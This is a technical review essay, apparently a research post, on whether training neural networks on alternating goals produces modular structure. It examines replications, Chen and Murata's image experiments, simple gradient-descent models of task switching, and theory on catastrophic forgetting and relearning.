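John Wentworth's essay *Evolution of Modularity* introduced the 2005 result to AI safety researchers. In 2022, a team he mentored at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to repeat the retina experiment. They used an evolutionary algorithm, so their result is not direct evidence about gradient descent. Their networks had fewer than 20 units, and the task alternated between "left AND right" and "left OR right".

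The team measured modularity with Q, rescaled against networks with random connections. The networks were not modular under either fixed or alternating goals, by this measure or by inspection. Varying the mutation rate, population size and selection method did not make them modular.

The team wrote that the replication had "mostly failed", but they had not tried the logic circuits, and they used a simpler method of choosing parents than the original. They argued that an effect as general as the 2005 paper suggested should not depend on such details. The original procedure had other unusual features. According to notes on Kashtan and Alon in a genetic programming bibliography, it used a population of 600 and a set of "islands", sub-populations that evolved separately except that every 10 generations the algorithm copied the 50 best networks from each island to the others. It would take an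 exact repeat to tell whether the effect is absent or just fragile.

The team offered two explanations. Their algorithm may have been unable to find the modular solutions, or repeated switching between the same two goals may select networks that are good at that particular switch. A modular network should cope reasonably well with many changes, but an entangled network might cope even better with one specific change, in which case selection would not remove it.

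The second explanation is plausible for the retina goals because, as the table shows, both answers depend only on the number of objects. "Left AND right" requires two, and "left OR right" requires at least one. A network could therefore count the objects and move a single threshold at each switch. Its earlier layers could mix information from the two sides in any way that gives the correct total. Such a network would adapt almost instantly without a separate output for each side.

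This shortcut would fail on a goal such as "left but not right", which requires different answers when the only object is on the left and when it is on the right. Experimenters could include such a goal in the rotation to discourage the shortcut, or save it for a final test to detect the shortcut. The two XOR goals allow a similar shortcut, since both depend only on how many of the XORs are true.

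The team also found no existing definition of a modular change of goal, so they proposed one. A change from loss L₁ to loss L₂ is modular if there are two networks, one good at each, whose weights differ only inside a single module. A reader pointed out that this is too easy to satisfy. If a task needs only 10% of a large network's weights, one can call those weights the module and leave the rest unchanged, so almost any two tasks qualify. Removing the unused weights before applying the definition might help, but it requires a reliable way to identify them.

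The definition is still useful when choosing tasks. An experimenter should be able to describe a network that solves both tasks, say which part changes when the task switches, and explain why the rest stays useful. This takes one sentence for the XOR goals but is much harder for ships and aeroplanes.

*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated gene networks with alternating target patterns of gene activity and also found no increase in modularity, for any combination of settings. The researchers suspected this was because the whole target changed each time, so they tried a version in which only half the genes were involved, but modularity still did not evolve. An earlier study by Espinosa-Soto and Wagner had found increased modularity with two partly overlapping targets, but it presented them simultaneously. The two models also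 differed in how they represented genes and in the kind of disturbance they applied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alternation. It does show that partial overlap between goals is not always enough to produce modularity.

A test can fail to find modules because of how it measures them. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* compared two tasks with no shared computational requirements, in networks of tanh units. Only 30% of the units were specialised, and a unit-by-unit analysis found no modules. When the researchers analysed combinations of units instead, they found a clear double dissociation, meaning that one set of combinations mattered mainly for one task and another set for the other. Q can miss this kind of separation because it treats each unit as a node in a graph, so a null result on Q is weaker evidence than a null result on removal tests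 that include combinations of units.

Clune and colleagues evolved modular solutions to the retina task in 2013 under a fixed goal by penalizing connections. A lack of modular solutions therefore can't explain the 2022 result.

### Drawing the goals at random

The 2022 team's remedy was to keep the sub-problems fixed but draw their combination at random, preferably without repeating one, so that a network could not tune itself to one particular switch. The random goals in the 2005 experiments, by contrast, had no common sub-problems.

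The retina task offers too few combinations for this, because only 10 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of "left" and "right" depend on both sides. The team instead suggested showing a network two handwritten digits, *x* and *y*, and training it to calculate *ax* + *by*, with new values of *a* and *b* after each block. The network would not receive *a* and *b* as inputs, so it would have to adapt to them through the loss.

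One person ran a small version of this test on an ordinary image network. The two digits appeared side by side in a single picture, and the second-to-last layer had just two units. In the varying condition, *a* and *b* were random integers from −8 to 8, excluding zero, and they changed every 10 epochs (passes through the training examples). A 100-epoch run used nine random draws from the 256 possible pairs, then ended with 10 epochs of *a* = *b* = 1. The comparison networks learned *x* + *y* for all 100 epochs.

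To measure modularity, the experimenter kept one digit fixed, replaced the other and recorded how much the network's activity changed:

change = |**v** − **w**| / √(|**v**| |**w**|)

Here **v** and **w** are lists of the units' activities before and after the replacement. If each digit has its own part of the network, changing one digit should leave many activities unchanged. The average was 0.68 for the fixed goal (spread about 0.02) and 0.55 for the varying goals (spread about 0.05), with about four random seeds in each condition.

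A drop of 19% is worth following up. Even perfect separation would not bring the score to zero, because the part of the network that handles the changed digit must still respond. If that part accounted for half of the squared activity and responded as strongly as the units of an entangled network, the score would be 1/√2, or 71%, of the entangled network's score, a drop of 29%. The observed drop is not small relative to 29%, provided that the comparison networks were fully entangled, which nobody checked.

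But the score could also fall without any separation if every unit became somewhat less sensitive to which digit was present, because all the activities would then change less. The varying goals also had larger target values, because the coefficients went up to 8, and this might alter the size and pattern of the activities. Some runs with varying goals failed to learn, and the reported average excludes them.

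The experiment also lacked the controls needed to attribute the difference to alternation. It included no untrained network, no check that the two groups had the same error on *x* + *y*, and no removal test. Most importantly, it included no network trained on the same values of *a* and *b* in random order, with those values supplied as a cue.

Even randomly drawn coefficients don't force the two digits into separate units. Suppose the two units in the second-to-last layer contain *p* = *x* + *y* and *q* = *x* − *y*. Since

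*ax* + *by* = ½(*a* + *b*)*p* + ½(*a* − *b*)*q*

the output layer can produce every goal in the family by changing two weights, which is exactly as many as it would need if the units contained *x* and *y*. Varying *a* and *b* forces the network to preserve information about both digits, but it can preserve that information in a mixed form. The digits would then be separable as combinations of units and not as individual units.

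An experimenter who wants separate units needs something that discourages mixing. One option is to use goals that apply a different nonlinear operation to each digit, such as asking whether *x* is even and *y* is greater than 5, because a linear output layer can't then undo a mixture. Extra layers still could, so such goals at best make separation more likely, and the experimenter has to use the removal test to check whether it happened.

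### Alternating image categories with gradient descent

Chen and Murata, in *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals* (2020), used gradient descent to train a network on alternating tasks with real images. They used 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and gave the network no cue about which task it was doing. One pair of tasks was the yes-or-no questions about aeroplanes and ships described earlier, and other runs alternated between as many as ten categories.

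The network had four convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the picture, followed by a layer of 512 units and an output layer. It trained for 600 epochs using stochastic gradient descent without momentum or any other memory of past gradients. The switching interval ranged from 1 to 100 epochs.

Chen and Murata measured how quickly each network relearned aeroplanes at the end. The alternating networks reached 96.5% accuracy on the training pictures within a few epochs, faster than a network that had trained only on ships, though always answering "no" would give 90%. With an interval of 100 epochs and more than six tasks, however, they relearned more slowly than the ship-only network. With two or three tasks, longer intervals harmed relearning less and improved accuracy.

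The comparison can't show that alternation protected earlier learning. The ship-only network was meant to represent one that had forgotten aeroplanes, but it had never trained on them. The alternating networks had seen the aeroplane labels many times, so they would probably have a head start even if they had kept only useful features. The ship-only network also trained with a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the alternating networks. Chen and Murata chose the lower rate to keep training stable and argued that it could not by itself explain so large a difference. They did not test mixed training.

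To analyze the networks' structure, they treated the filters' input and output channels as nodes, removed the less important connections, and counted small patterns called motifs. In a bifan, two nodes each connect to the same two nodes in the next layer. In a diamond, one node connects to two others, which both connect to a fourth. Both motifs were more common in trained networks than in networks of the same shape with random weights, and the difference was larger after alternating training than after training on a fixed goal.

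Kashtan and Alon had found these motifs in their evolved modular networks, so Chen and Murata interpreted them as a sign of modularity. But the motifs can also be common in a network with no separate parts. If two layers of 32 channels are fully connected, they contain 496² = 246,016 bifans, and dividing the channels into separate groups would reduce that number. A high count after pruning shows that the remaining connections are concentrated among certain channels, but not which task those channels serve or whether the network could still do one task without the other's channels.

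The tasks were also a poor test of modularly varying goals. Chen and Murata acknowledged that their categories have no clear common sub-problems and relied instead on pictures sharing features such as edges and curves. Tasks that share these features have reason to share early layers, but there is no obvious reason for later layers to form the separate, reusable parts that the XOR goals would favour.

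Their second paper, *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020), measured Q directly. The network alternated between aeroplanes and trucks every epoch, and the training procedure also shrank its filter weights by multiplying them by 0.99. The paper reports these scores for the final networks:

| Training | Q |
|---|---|
| None (average of ten networks) | 0.142 |
| Aeroplanes only, learning rate 0.07 | 0.187 |
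| Trucks for 100 epochs, then aeroplanes for 600 | 0.193 |
| Weight shrinkage without alternation | 0.200 |
| Alternation with weight shrinkage, learning rate 0.1 | 0.204 |
| Aeroplanes only, learning rate 0.01 | 0.234 |

The alternating network scored 0.0176 higher than the network trained on aeroplanes at a learning rate of 0.07. Shrinking the weights without alternating produced 0.0130 of that difference, or about three quarters. The remaining 0.0046 is too small to interpret from single networks, especially since the learning rates also differed. Later in the same paper, a fixed-goal network with a learning rate of 0.01 scored 0.234, well above the alternating network. The learning rate seems to affect Q more than alternation does.

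Other comparisons went in the expected direction. When the fixed task was birds, the alternating network scored 0.220 and the fixed-task network scored 0.186. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset with more categories, the scores were 0.219 and 0.198. Q also tended to rise as the number of alternating tasks grew from two to eight. These results make a real effect more plausible, but they don't separate it from the effects of the learning rate, the shrinkage or the greater variety of training labels.

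The second paper also tested how quickly the networks learned new categories. The network that had alternated between aeroplanes and trucks learned to recognise cats and ships faster than the one trained only on aeroplanes, and its advantage was larger on cats. Training on eight categories helped more than training on two. But a network that had alternated between aeroplanes and deer learned ships more slowly than the aeroplane-only network.

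Chen and Murata attribute the faster learning to modularity because connections within the groups changed less than connections between them when the network learned a new category. Another of their experiments makes that explanation doubtful. They trained networks on aeroplanes alone and shrank only the connections between groups, which raised Q to between 0.44 and 0.55. These networks learned new categories faster than an ordinary fixed-goal network, but less well than the alternating networks, whose Q was only about 0.20. If modularity were the main reason for fast learning, the networks with the higher Q should have done better. A simpler explanation is that training on several categories produces features that are useful for the next one. Mixed training would probably provide much of that benefit, and this would be easy to test.

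### Later work

Few gradient-based attempts have followed. Lu Chen's final grant report for fiscal year 2021, *Designing Neural Network for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting Inspired by Brain Modularity*, describes an extension to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. Networks that were repeatedly exposed to different environments lost less performance in an unfamiliar one than networks trained only in their immediate environment. The report's summary gives no modularity scores and no comparison with mixed training, so it provides little evidence about whether separate parts formed.

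Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, used tasks that more plausibly share sub-problems. Their networks learned up to 20 related tasks involving working memory, decisions, classification and the suppression of responses. Each batch used a randomly chosen task, so training mixed the tasks rather than alternating them in long blocks. Q rose with the number of tasks in networks with 16 or 25 units, but had no clear relationship with it in networks with 32 or 64 units.

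A shortage of units may therefore encourage modularity even without alternation. The smaller networks also performed worse, which makes the comparison between sizes harder to interpret, but modularity increased with the number of tasks at both small sizes. In a separate experiment, networks that gained their connections gradually during training became more modular than networks that started with all 800.

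These results mean that the choice of tasks for an experiment on alternation depends on network size. The same tasks could give a null result in a large network and higher Q in a small one, whatever the schedule. Testing two or three sizes would show whether this happens.

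## Choosing how often to switch: what alternation does to gradient descent

After choosing the tasks, an experimenter has to choose how long to train on each one before switching. Very short intervals make alternating training behave like mixed training, while very long ones let training on one task overwrite what the network learned from another. A model with a single weight is enough to work out when an interval is too long.

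### One weight and two opposed tasks

Suppose a model has one weight, *t*. Task A has the loss (*t* − 1)²/2 and task B has the loss (*t* + 1)²/2. The best value for A is 1 and the best value for B is −1, so the tasks conflict. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A changes *t* to *t* − 0.1(*t* − 1), which removes a tenth of the distance to 1. After *k* steps on A, a fraction *r* = 0.9^*k* of the original distance is left.

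If the tasks alternate in blocks of *k* steps, the weight settles into a cycle. Let *a* be its value at the end of each A block. By symmetry, its value at the end of each B block is −*a*. An A block therefore starts at a distance of 1 + *a* from its target and ends at a distance of 1 − *a*, so

1 − *a* = *r*(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

| Training | Weight at the end of an A block | Loss on A | Loss on B |
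|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alternating, 1 step per block | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Alternating, 10 steps per block | 0.48 | 0.13 | 1.10 |
| Alternating, 50 steps per block | 0.99 | less than 0.001 | 1.98 |

Switching at every step keeps the weight close to the compromise that mixed training produces. With 50 steps per block, each task overwrites the other almost completely. No intermediate block length gives a low loss on both tasks, because the average of the two losses at the end of a block is (1 + *a*²)/2, which only rises as the blocks get longer.

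Relearning doesn't speed up either. With 50-step blocks, the loss on A takes 29 steps to fall below 0.005 after every return to A, compared with 22 steps from *t* = 0, before any training. If a real network relearns a task faster with each return, it must be doing something this model can't, such as improving features that both tasks use or building a separate subnetwork.

Whether an interval counts as long depends on the learning rate and on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weight moves. A block of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 ends at 0.46, almost the same place as a block of 10 steps at 0.1. If the curvature of both losses were 100 times smaller, a 50-step block at a learning rate of 0.1 would end at only 0.025. A large network has directions of both high and low curvature, so the same interval can overwrite some combinations of weights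 while leaving others at a compromise between the tasks.

An experimenter should therefore try several intervals, perhaps spaced by factors of ten, at a fixed learning rate, and record both losses at the end of every block. Intervals measured in epochs may all be long. Even Chen and Murata's shortest interval was a full pass through the training images.

### Two weights that never specialise

One weight can't specialise, so suppose the output is *w*₁ + *w*₂, and that it should be 1 for A and −1 for B. A designer might want *w*₁ = 1 for A and *w*₂ = −1 for B, with some way of switching off the idle weight. Gradient descent makes no progress towards this arrangement because both weights always have the same gradient, which on task A is *w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1. Every step changes both weights by the same amount, so *w*₁ − *w*₂ keeps its starting value.

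For example, if the weights start at 0.3 and 0.1 and each block has 10 steps, they end up alternating between (0.50, 0.30) after A and (−0.30, −0.50) after B. Both weights move in the same direction, which depends on the current task. Longer blocks make them move further but can't widen the gap between them.

Weights need different gradients to specialise. Gates can provide them. In the model that Sandbrink and colleagues studied, each path's update is the shared error multiplied by that path's gate, so unequal gates break the symmetry. Ordinary networks are not exactly symmetric either, because their units start from different random weights and respond to different inputs. But those differences need not match the tasks, and nothing in this example suggests that alternation would make them match.

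### How the order of two steps matters

*Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis* (Dherin, 2023) treats the same question more generally, for any pair of smooth losses and a small learning rate. It compares real gradient steps with gradient flow, the smooth path the weights would follow if the steps were infinitely small. In backward error analysis, the aim is to find a slightly altered flow that passes through the points the real steps reach. The alterations show what the steps tend towards besides a lower loss.

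For one step on A followed by one step on B, the altered flow is

dθ/ds = −∇(L_A + L_B) − (η/4)∇(|∇L_A|² + |∇L_B|²) + (η/2)[∇L_A, ∇L_B]

plus terms of order η². The first part lowers the summed loss, as mixed training does. The next part favours flat regions, where the gradients are small, and also appears in training on a single task. The last part contains the Lie bracket of the two gradients:

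[∇L_A, ∇L_B] = H_B∇L_A − H_A∇L_B

H_A and H_B are the Hessians, tables of second derivatives that describe how each task's gradient changes with the weights. The bracket compares how much a step on A changes B's gradient with how much a step on B changes A's. If the bracket is zero everywhere, following the gradient flow of A and then B gives the same weights as following B and then A.

In the one-weight model, both Hessians are 1, so the bracket is (*t* − 1) − (*t* + 1) = −2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the bracket contributes −0.1 to the flow, while the summed loss contributes −2*t*. The two contributions cancel at *t* = −0.05, which is where the weight ends each B block when the task changes at every step. The bracket therefore accounts for the small difference between mixed training and the fastest alternation.

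The bracket is zero when the tasks use separate weights, because H_B then has non-zero entries only for B's weights, where A's gradient is zero. This makes H_B∇L_A zero, and H_A∇L_B is zero for the same reason. Dherin conjectures that a non-zero bracket may be linked to catastrophic forgetting, but doesn't test this with an experiment.

The bracket changes sign when the order of the tasks is reversed, so the formula doesn't support the idea that alternation pushes a network towards separate weights to eliminate the bracket. Such a pressure would have to act in the same direction whichever task came first. In the one-weight model, the bracket moves the balance point to −0.05 for A then B and to 0.05 for B then A. If both orders are equally common, the two effects cancel. If the tasks strictly alternate, the two values describe the same cycle at the end of a B block and at the end of an A block.

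Dherin points out that the bracket is also likely to be close to zero for two batches of the same task, which use the same weights in the same way. A small bracket is therefore not evidence that the weights have separated.

The formula covers one step per task. By the same reasoning, the one-weight model should end a block of *k* steps at about *k*η/2. That gives 0.5 for 10 steps, close to the true value of 0.48, but 2.5 for 50 steps, which is impossible because the weight can never exceed 1. The expansion is therefore useful only for fast switching.

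### Agreeing gradients

Mixed training takes a single step on both tasks together. Dherin's formula for a joint step on L_A + L_B has the same flatness terms, but instead of the bracket it adds this term to the loss:

(η/2) ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The dot product is positive when the gradients agree and negative when they oppose each other. Since training lowers the loss, a joint step is slightly biased toward regions where the gradients oppose each other. Dherin considers this potentially harmful, because opposed gradients partly cancel and learning may stall. The dot-product term disappears at any point that solves both tasks, since both gradients are zero there.

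When the steps are successive, B's gradient comes from weights that the step on A has already changed. Compared with a joint step from the same starting point, this adds η²H_B∇L_A to the total movement. The reverse order adds η²H_A∇L_B. The average over the two orders is

(η²/2)(H_B∇L_A + H_A∇L_B) = (η²/2)∇(∇L_A · ∇L_B)

which moves the weights towards regions where the gradients agree.

Reptile (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) uses this effect to search for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. It takes several steps on one task, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the resulting weights, then repeats with another task. Successive steps on a task use different batches, so the method favours weights for which a step on one batch also helps with the others. In alternating training, the same algebra applies to batches from different tasks.

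Alternating steps favor agreement between the tasks' gradients only when compared with a joint step. The joint step itself favors opposed gradients when compared with gradient flow on the summed loss, and the two effects cancel exactly. At this level of accuracy, alternating single steps in a random order therefore has no net preference relative to gradient flow.

Even a strong preference for agreement between the tasks' gradients would not separate the tasks. If the tasks used entirely separate weights, the dot product of their gradients would be exactly zero. Anything that pushes it above zero favours shared weights that help both tasks, so this effect works against separation, if it matters at all.

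### Repeating tasks that share a solution

Repetition works out differently when the tasks don't contradict each other. Suppose a model has two weights, task A requires *w*₁ = 1, and task B requires *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2. The weights (1, 1) solve both. If each block is long enough to solve its task completely, gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights to the nearest point that solves the current task:

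| Block | Weights after the block | Error on A, 1 − *w*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 1 |
| A | (1, 0) | 0 |
| B | (1.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
| B | (1.25, 0.75) | −0.25 |
| A | (1, 0.75) | 0 |
| B | (1.125, 0.875) | −0.125 |

The error on A after a B block halves with every cycle, even though the blocks are already so long that extending them wouldn't help. But the weights haven't separated, since both tasks still use *w*₁ and removing it would harm both. The same process occurs in the 2009 model by Kashtan and colleagues, where the shared solution happened to be modular because of the goals they chose.

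In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) proved general results about this for linear models with more weights than each task can determine. They assumed that some set of weights solves every task, and they trained on each task until its error reached zero. Each block of training then moves the weights to the nearest solution of the current task (a projection), which never takes them further from the shared solution. They defined forgetting as the average squared error on all the tasks seen so far, scaled so that it can't exceed 1.

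A solution shared by all tasks doesn't prevent forgetting if the tasks never repeat. Evron and colleagues constructed long sequences of tasks, each appearing once, in which forgetting comes arbitrarily close to 1. Neighbouring tasks in these sequences are similar, so each block moves the weights only slightly, but the last task is nearly perpendicular to most of the earlier ones.

When two tasks alternate, forgetting can't become that bad. If a single angle θ describes how far apart the tasks' inputs point, then forgetting after *n* blocks (*n*/2 full cycles) is at most

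½ (cos² θ)^(*n*−1) (1 − cos² θ)

| Angle between the tasks | Limit after 1 cycle | Limit after 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 10° (similar) | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 45° | 0.125 | less than 0.000001 |
| 80° (nearly unrelated) | 0.015 | practically 0 |

Moderately similar tasks cause the most forgetting after one cycle, but very similar tasks cause the most after ten, because each block moves the weights only a short distance towards the shared solution. Experiments on task similarity could therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on how many cycles they run. If the angle between the tasks is the worst one for *n* blocks, forgetting falls roughly as 1/(2e*n*), where e is about 2.718.

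With three or more tasks in a fixed cycle, the guarantee is weaker. For *T* tasks, the worst-case forgetting after *n* blocks lies between *T*²/(24e*n*) and *T*²/√*n*, once there have been more than *T* cycles. The lower bound implies that some sets of ten tasks need at least 150 blocks before forgetting drops below 0.01.

### Random order and fixed cycles

For tasks in random order, the 2022 bound was 9(*d* − *r*)/*n*, where *d* is the number of weights and *r* is the average number of independent constraints per task. It no longer depends on the number of tasks, but it grows with *d*, so it is loose for a model with millions of weights. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), Evron, Levinstein and colleagues removed the dependence on *d* by proving that solving one task completely is equivalent to a single gradient step on a modified loss. Their bound falls as 1/*n*^¼. They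 also proved that a random order can prevent catastrophic forgetting in a long sequence even if no task repeats.

A rate of 1/*n*^¼ is very slow, since cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many blocks. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) noted how far this was from 1/*n*, which no continual learning scheme can beat in the worst case. The gap has now closed. Dereziński and Dong (2026) established the 1/*n* rate for solving a system of equations one randomly chosen equation at a time in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*. Gemini Deep Think suggested the approach, and ChatGPT Pro completed the proof. In October, Schliserman and Koren (2026) obtained 1/*n* by a different method in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* and applied it to forgetting in linear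 regression.

Random order can be faster or slower than a fixed cycle. It was faster in the 2022 demonstration, which used 128 tasks chosen to make cycling slow. Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, analysed fixed cycles in which each task is a single equation, and found that the speed depends heavily on the order of the equations and the correlations between them. Cycling is faster than random order when the correlations are weak. If all the equations are perpendicular to one another, or all are parallel, a single cycle solves them.

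All of these guarantees are for linear models and require a shared solution, which the opposed one-weight tasks don't have. In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) extended the projection argument to deep networks, including common ones without bias terms, trained with a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous weights. In a deep network, the set of weights that solves a task can be curved, so moving to the nearest solution of each task in turn may never reach a point that solves them all. Schliserman and colleagues found that forgetting could be catastrophic with only four weights and two tasks, even when a shared solution existed. They could guarantee convergence only when training started near a shared solution.

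In an experiment, forgetting that shrinks from cycle to cycle may come from a shared solution rather than from separate parts.

### Which tasks to place next to each other

With more than two tasks, the experimenter also has to choose their order. According to the projection argument, dissimilar tasks should go next to each other, because each block then moves the weights further towards the shared solution. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) tested two rules for choosing the next task. One picks the remaining task that would move the weights furthest, and the other picks the one with the largest error. Both rules reduced the average loss faster than random order on artificial regression tasks. A similar approach also worked for classifying CIFAR-100 images, with only a linear layer trained on top of a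 pretrained network.

However, this kind of order fails catastrophically on some specially constructed tasks if each task appears only once. Allowing tasks to repeat restores convergence, with a bound that falls as 1/*n*^⅓. Alternating training returns to every task, so the risk is smaller there.

Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, considered tasks with different best weights, each appearing once, with one pass through its data. When the losses curve upwards in every direction, their upper bound on forgetting is lower with similar tasks spaced apart if each task has enough data, and lower with them placed together if it doesn't. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the curvature of the one-weight model, the threshold is 14 steps per task. If the losses were 100 times flatter, it would be about 1,400. The order with the lowest bound may not be the order with the least forgetting.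 In their experiments with neural networks, accuracy was higher when there was less data per task, which fits the one-weight model, where short blocks work better.

The most direct evidence about task order in alternating training comes from recurrent networks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) trained networks of 64 units on four tasks in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. In "Go" tasks, the network had to choose the stronger of two noisy signals, and in "Anti" tasks the weaker one. Each type also had a version with a delay before the response. The networks received a task cue, trained on each task for 200 epochs, and went through all four tasks ten times.

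The networks did better when conflicting tasks alternated (Go, Anti, Delay Go, Delay Anti) than when similar tasks were grouped (Go, Delay Go, Anti, Delay Anti). Wang and colleagues suggest that training on two similar tasks in a row drives the network into a narrow region from which it is harder to adapt to the opposite rule.

The difference in switching interval could explain the result more simply. The tasks conflict in the rule about which signal to choose, and that rule changes every 200 epochs in the alternating order but every 400 in the grouped order. The one-weight model predicts more overwriting from the longer interval alone. Repeating the grouped order with 100 epochs per task could tell the explanations apart.

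Wang and colleagues compared the two orders only on performance, so it is unknown whether either produced more separable parts. Another measurement suggests that the tasks continued to share weights. In the new type of network they propose, where all of a unit's outgoing weights have the same sign, training on Go and training on Anti changed the weights in opposing directions. They also took the weight change that turned a Delay Go network into a Delay Anti network and added it to a network trained on Go, which shifted performance towards Anti. Neither pattern appeared in an ordinary recurrent network. The new network had a task cue and could in principle have kept one set of weights for all four tasks, but some of its weights still seem to have moved back and forth at each switch, much like *t* in the one-weight model.

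## Recognising forgetting and relearning in a network with shared weights

Experimenters usually first see a curve of accuracy or loss on each task. Several processes can make these curves look like specialisation even though the tasks share most of their weights. Experimenters have to rule out these processes before concluding that alternation produced separate subnetworks.

Plain overwriting is the easiest kind of forgetting to recognise, because accuracy on the old task falls as soon as the new block starts and stays low until the old task returns. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 single-digit additions involving a one until it answered them all correctly, then on 17 involving a two. After a single round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set reliably. The new training even disrupted 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 at first,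 although both sets included them.

McCloskey and Cohen also trained a network on two lists that paired the same items with different responses. Part of the input identified the list, so the network had a task cue. It learned both lists easily when it trained on them together. When it trained on one after the other, it got almost none of the first list right after practising the second, despite the cue. People still got half of the first list right after the same amount of practice on the second. Adding units, changing the learning rate and training the network longer on the first list did not solve the problem.

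### Which layers forget

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the layers responsible for forgetting. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks. The first was to distinguish aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and the second was to distinguish dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each task had its own output layer, or head, and the two tasks shared all the layers below. The networks typically trained for 30 epochs on each task.

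The researchers compared each layer's activity on the same pictures before and after the second task. It had changed little in layers near the input but a lot in layers near the output. Freezing the layers nearest the input during the second task barely affected how well the network learned it, so those layers didn't need to change. In networks that had forgotten the first task, the researchers then restored some layers to their weights from before the second task. Restoring the layers nearest the head raised accuracy on the first task much more than restoring the same number of layers nearest the input.

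Giving each task its own copy of the last two stages of the network also recovered much of the lost accuracy. The late layers are therefore a good place to start looking for separate subnetworks in an image classifier, although tasks with very different inputs might need changes in earlier layers.

Some of the forgetting came from the new head, which started with random weights. The shared layers began adapting to it before it had learned anything. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained the new head alone for up to five epochs before training the rest, the networks forgot less and learned the second task about as well. In alternating training, both heads exist after the first cycle, so the first switch may cause more forgetting than later ones for a reason unrelated to specialisation.

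### Features that survive and speed up relearning

A network can fail a task while still containing most of the information needed to perform it. To measure how much remained, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the internal activity of networks that had forgotten the first task. The table gives accuracy on that task for three common designs of image network:

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
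|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After training on the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| After, with the new linear classifier | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Linear classifier on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The new classifier recovered 83% to 96% of the lost accuracy. It did much worse on untrained networks, so most of the useful information came from training. It could use every layer, and it relied more on the earlier ones after the network had forgotten. This fits the finding that the late layers had changed most.

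Surviving features can make relearning very fast. In the experiment closest to alternating training, Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks for 90 epochs on one task, 90 on the other, and 90 on the first again. Accuracy on the first task dropped sharply during the middle block, recovered quickly when the task returned, and ended higher than in networks trained only on the first task for all 270 epochs. The gain was larger for ResNet than for the other two designs.

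Training on the second task's pictures probably produced this curve by improving features that both tasks use. A subnetwork that survived the middle block intact is a less likely explanation. The network had separate heads, so an intact subnetwork would have stayed accurate throughout the block instead of regaining its accuracy only afterwards.

It helps to compare the alternating network with one that has trained on several other tasks of the same kind but never on the task being relearned. If the alternating network relearns the task no faster than the comparison network learns it, general features are enough to explain the speed. If it relearns the task much faster, it has probably kept something specific to that task, though this may still share weights with the other task.

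### Why moderately similar tasks can interfere most

Ramasesh and colleagues found seemingly conflicting results about which tasks cause the most forgetting. When a network first learned to distinguish two animals or two objects, it forgot less after a second task of the same type than after one of the other type. But the result reversed when the first task included two animals and two objects. Training on two more objects then harmed performance on the original objects more than on the animals.

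They explained this with a model in which the features stay fixed after the first task and only the last layer changes. A training step on the second task changes the output for an old picture *x* by

Δ*f*(*x*) = −η Σ Θ(*x*, *x*′) ∂L/∂*f*(*x*′)

The sum is over the new pictures *x*′. In each term, Θ(*x*, *x*′) is the dot product of the features of *x* and *x*′, and the last factor is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for *x*′.

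Suppose an old picture has features (1, 0) and a new one has (0.6, 0.8), so Θ is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a derivative of −1, one training step on the new picture raises the old picture's output by 0.06. If the new picture had features (0, 1), the old output would not change. If both pictures had features (1, 0), it would rise by 0.1, but this would do no harm if both tasks required a higher output. The network therefore forgets only when the tasks overlap enough for the new one to affect the old outputs and differ enough for the effect to be harmful.

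Training a network only to distinguish animals doesn't push it to represent objects very differently, so all the tasks overlap and the less similar one causes more forgetting. If the network has also learned to tell animals from objects, it represents them with different features, which protects what it has learned about one group when it trains on the other. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this explanation by blending the pictures and labels of a first task with those of a dissimilar one, and found that intermediate blends caused the most forgetting.

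Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) found the same pattern in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, using tasks whose similarity they could set exactly. In each task, a "student" network learned to reproduce a different "teacher" network's outputs on random inputs. Each teacher had fixed weights and one hidden unit. The student had two hidden units and a separate set of output weights for each task, so it could have used a separate hidden unit for each teacher.

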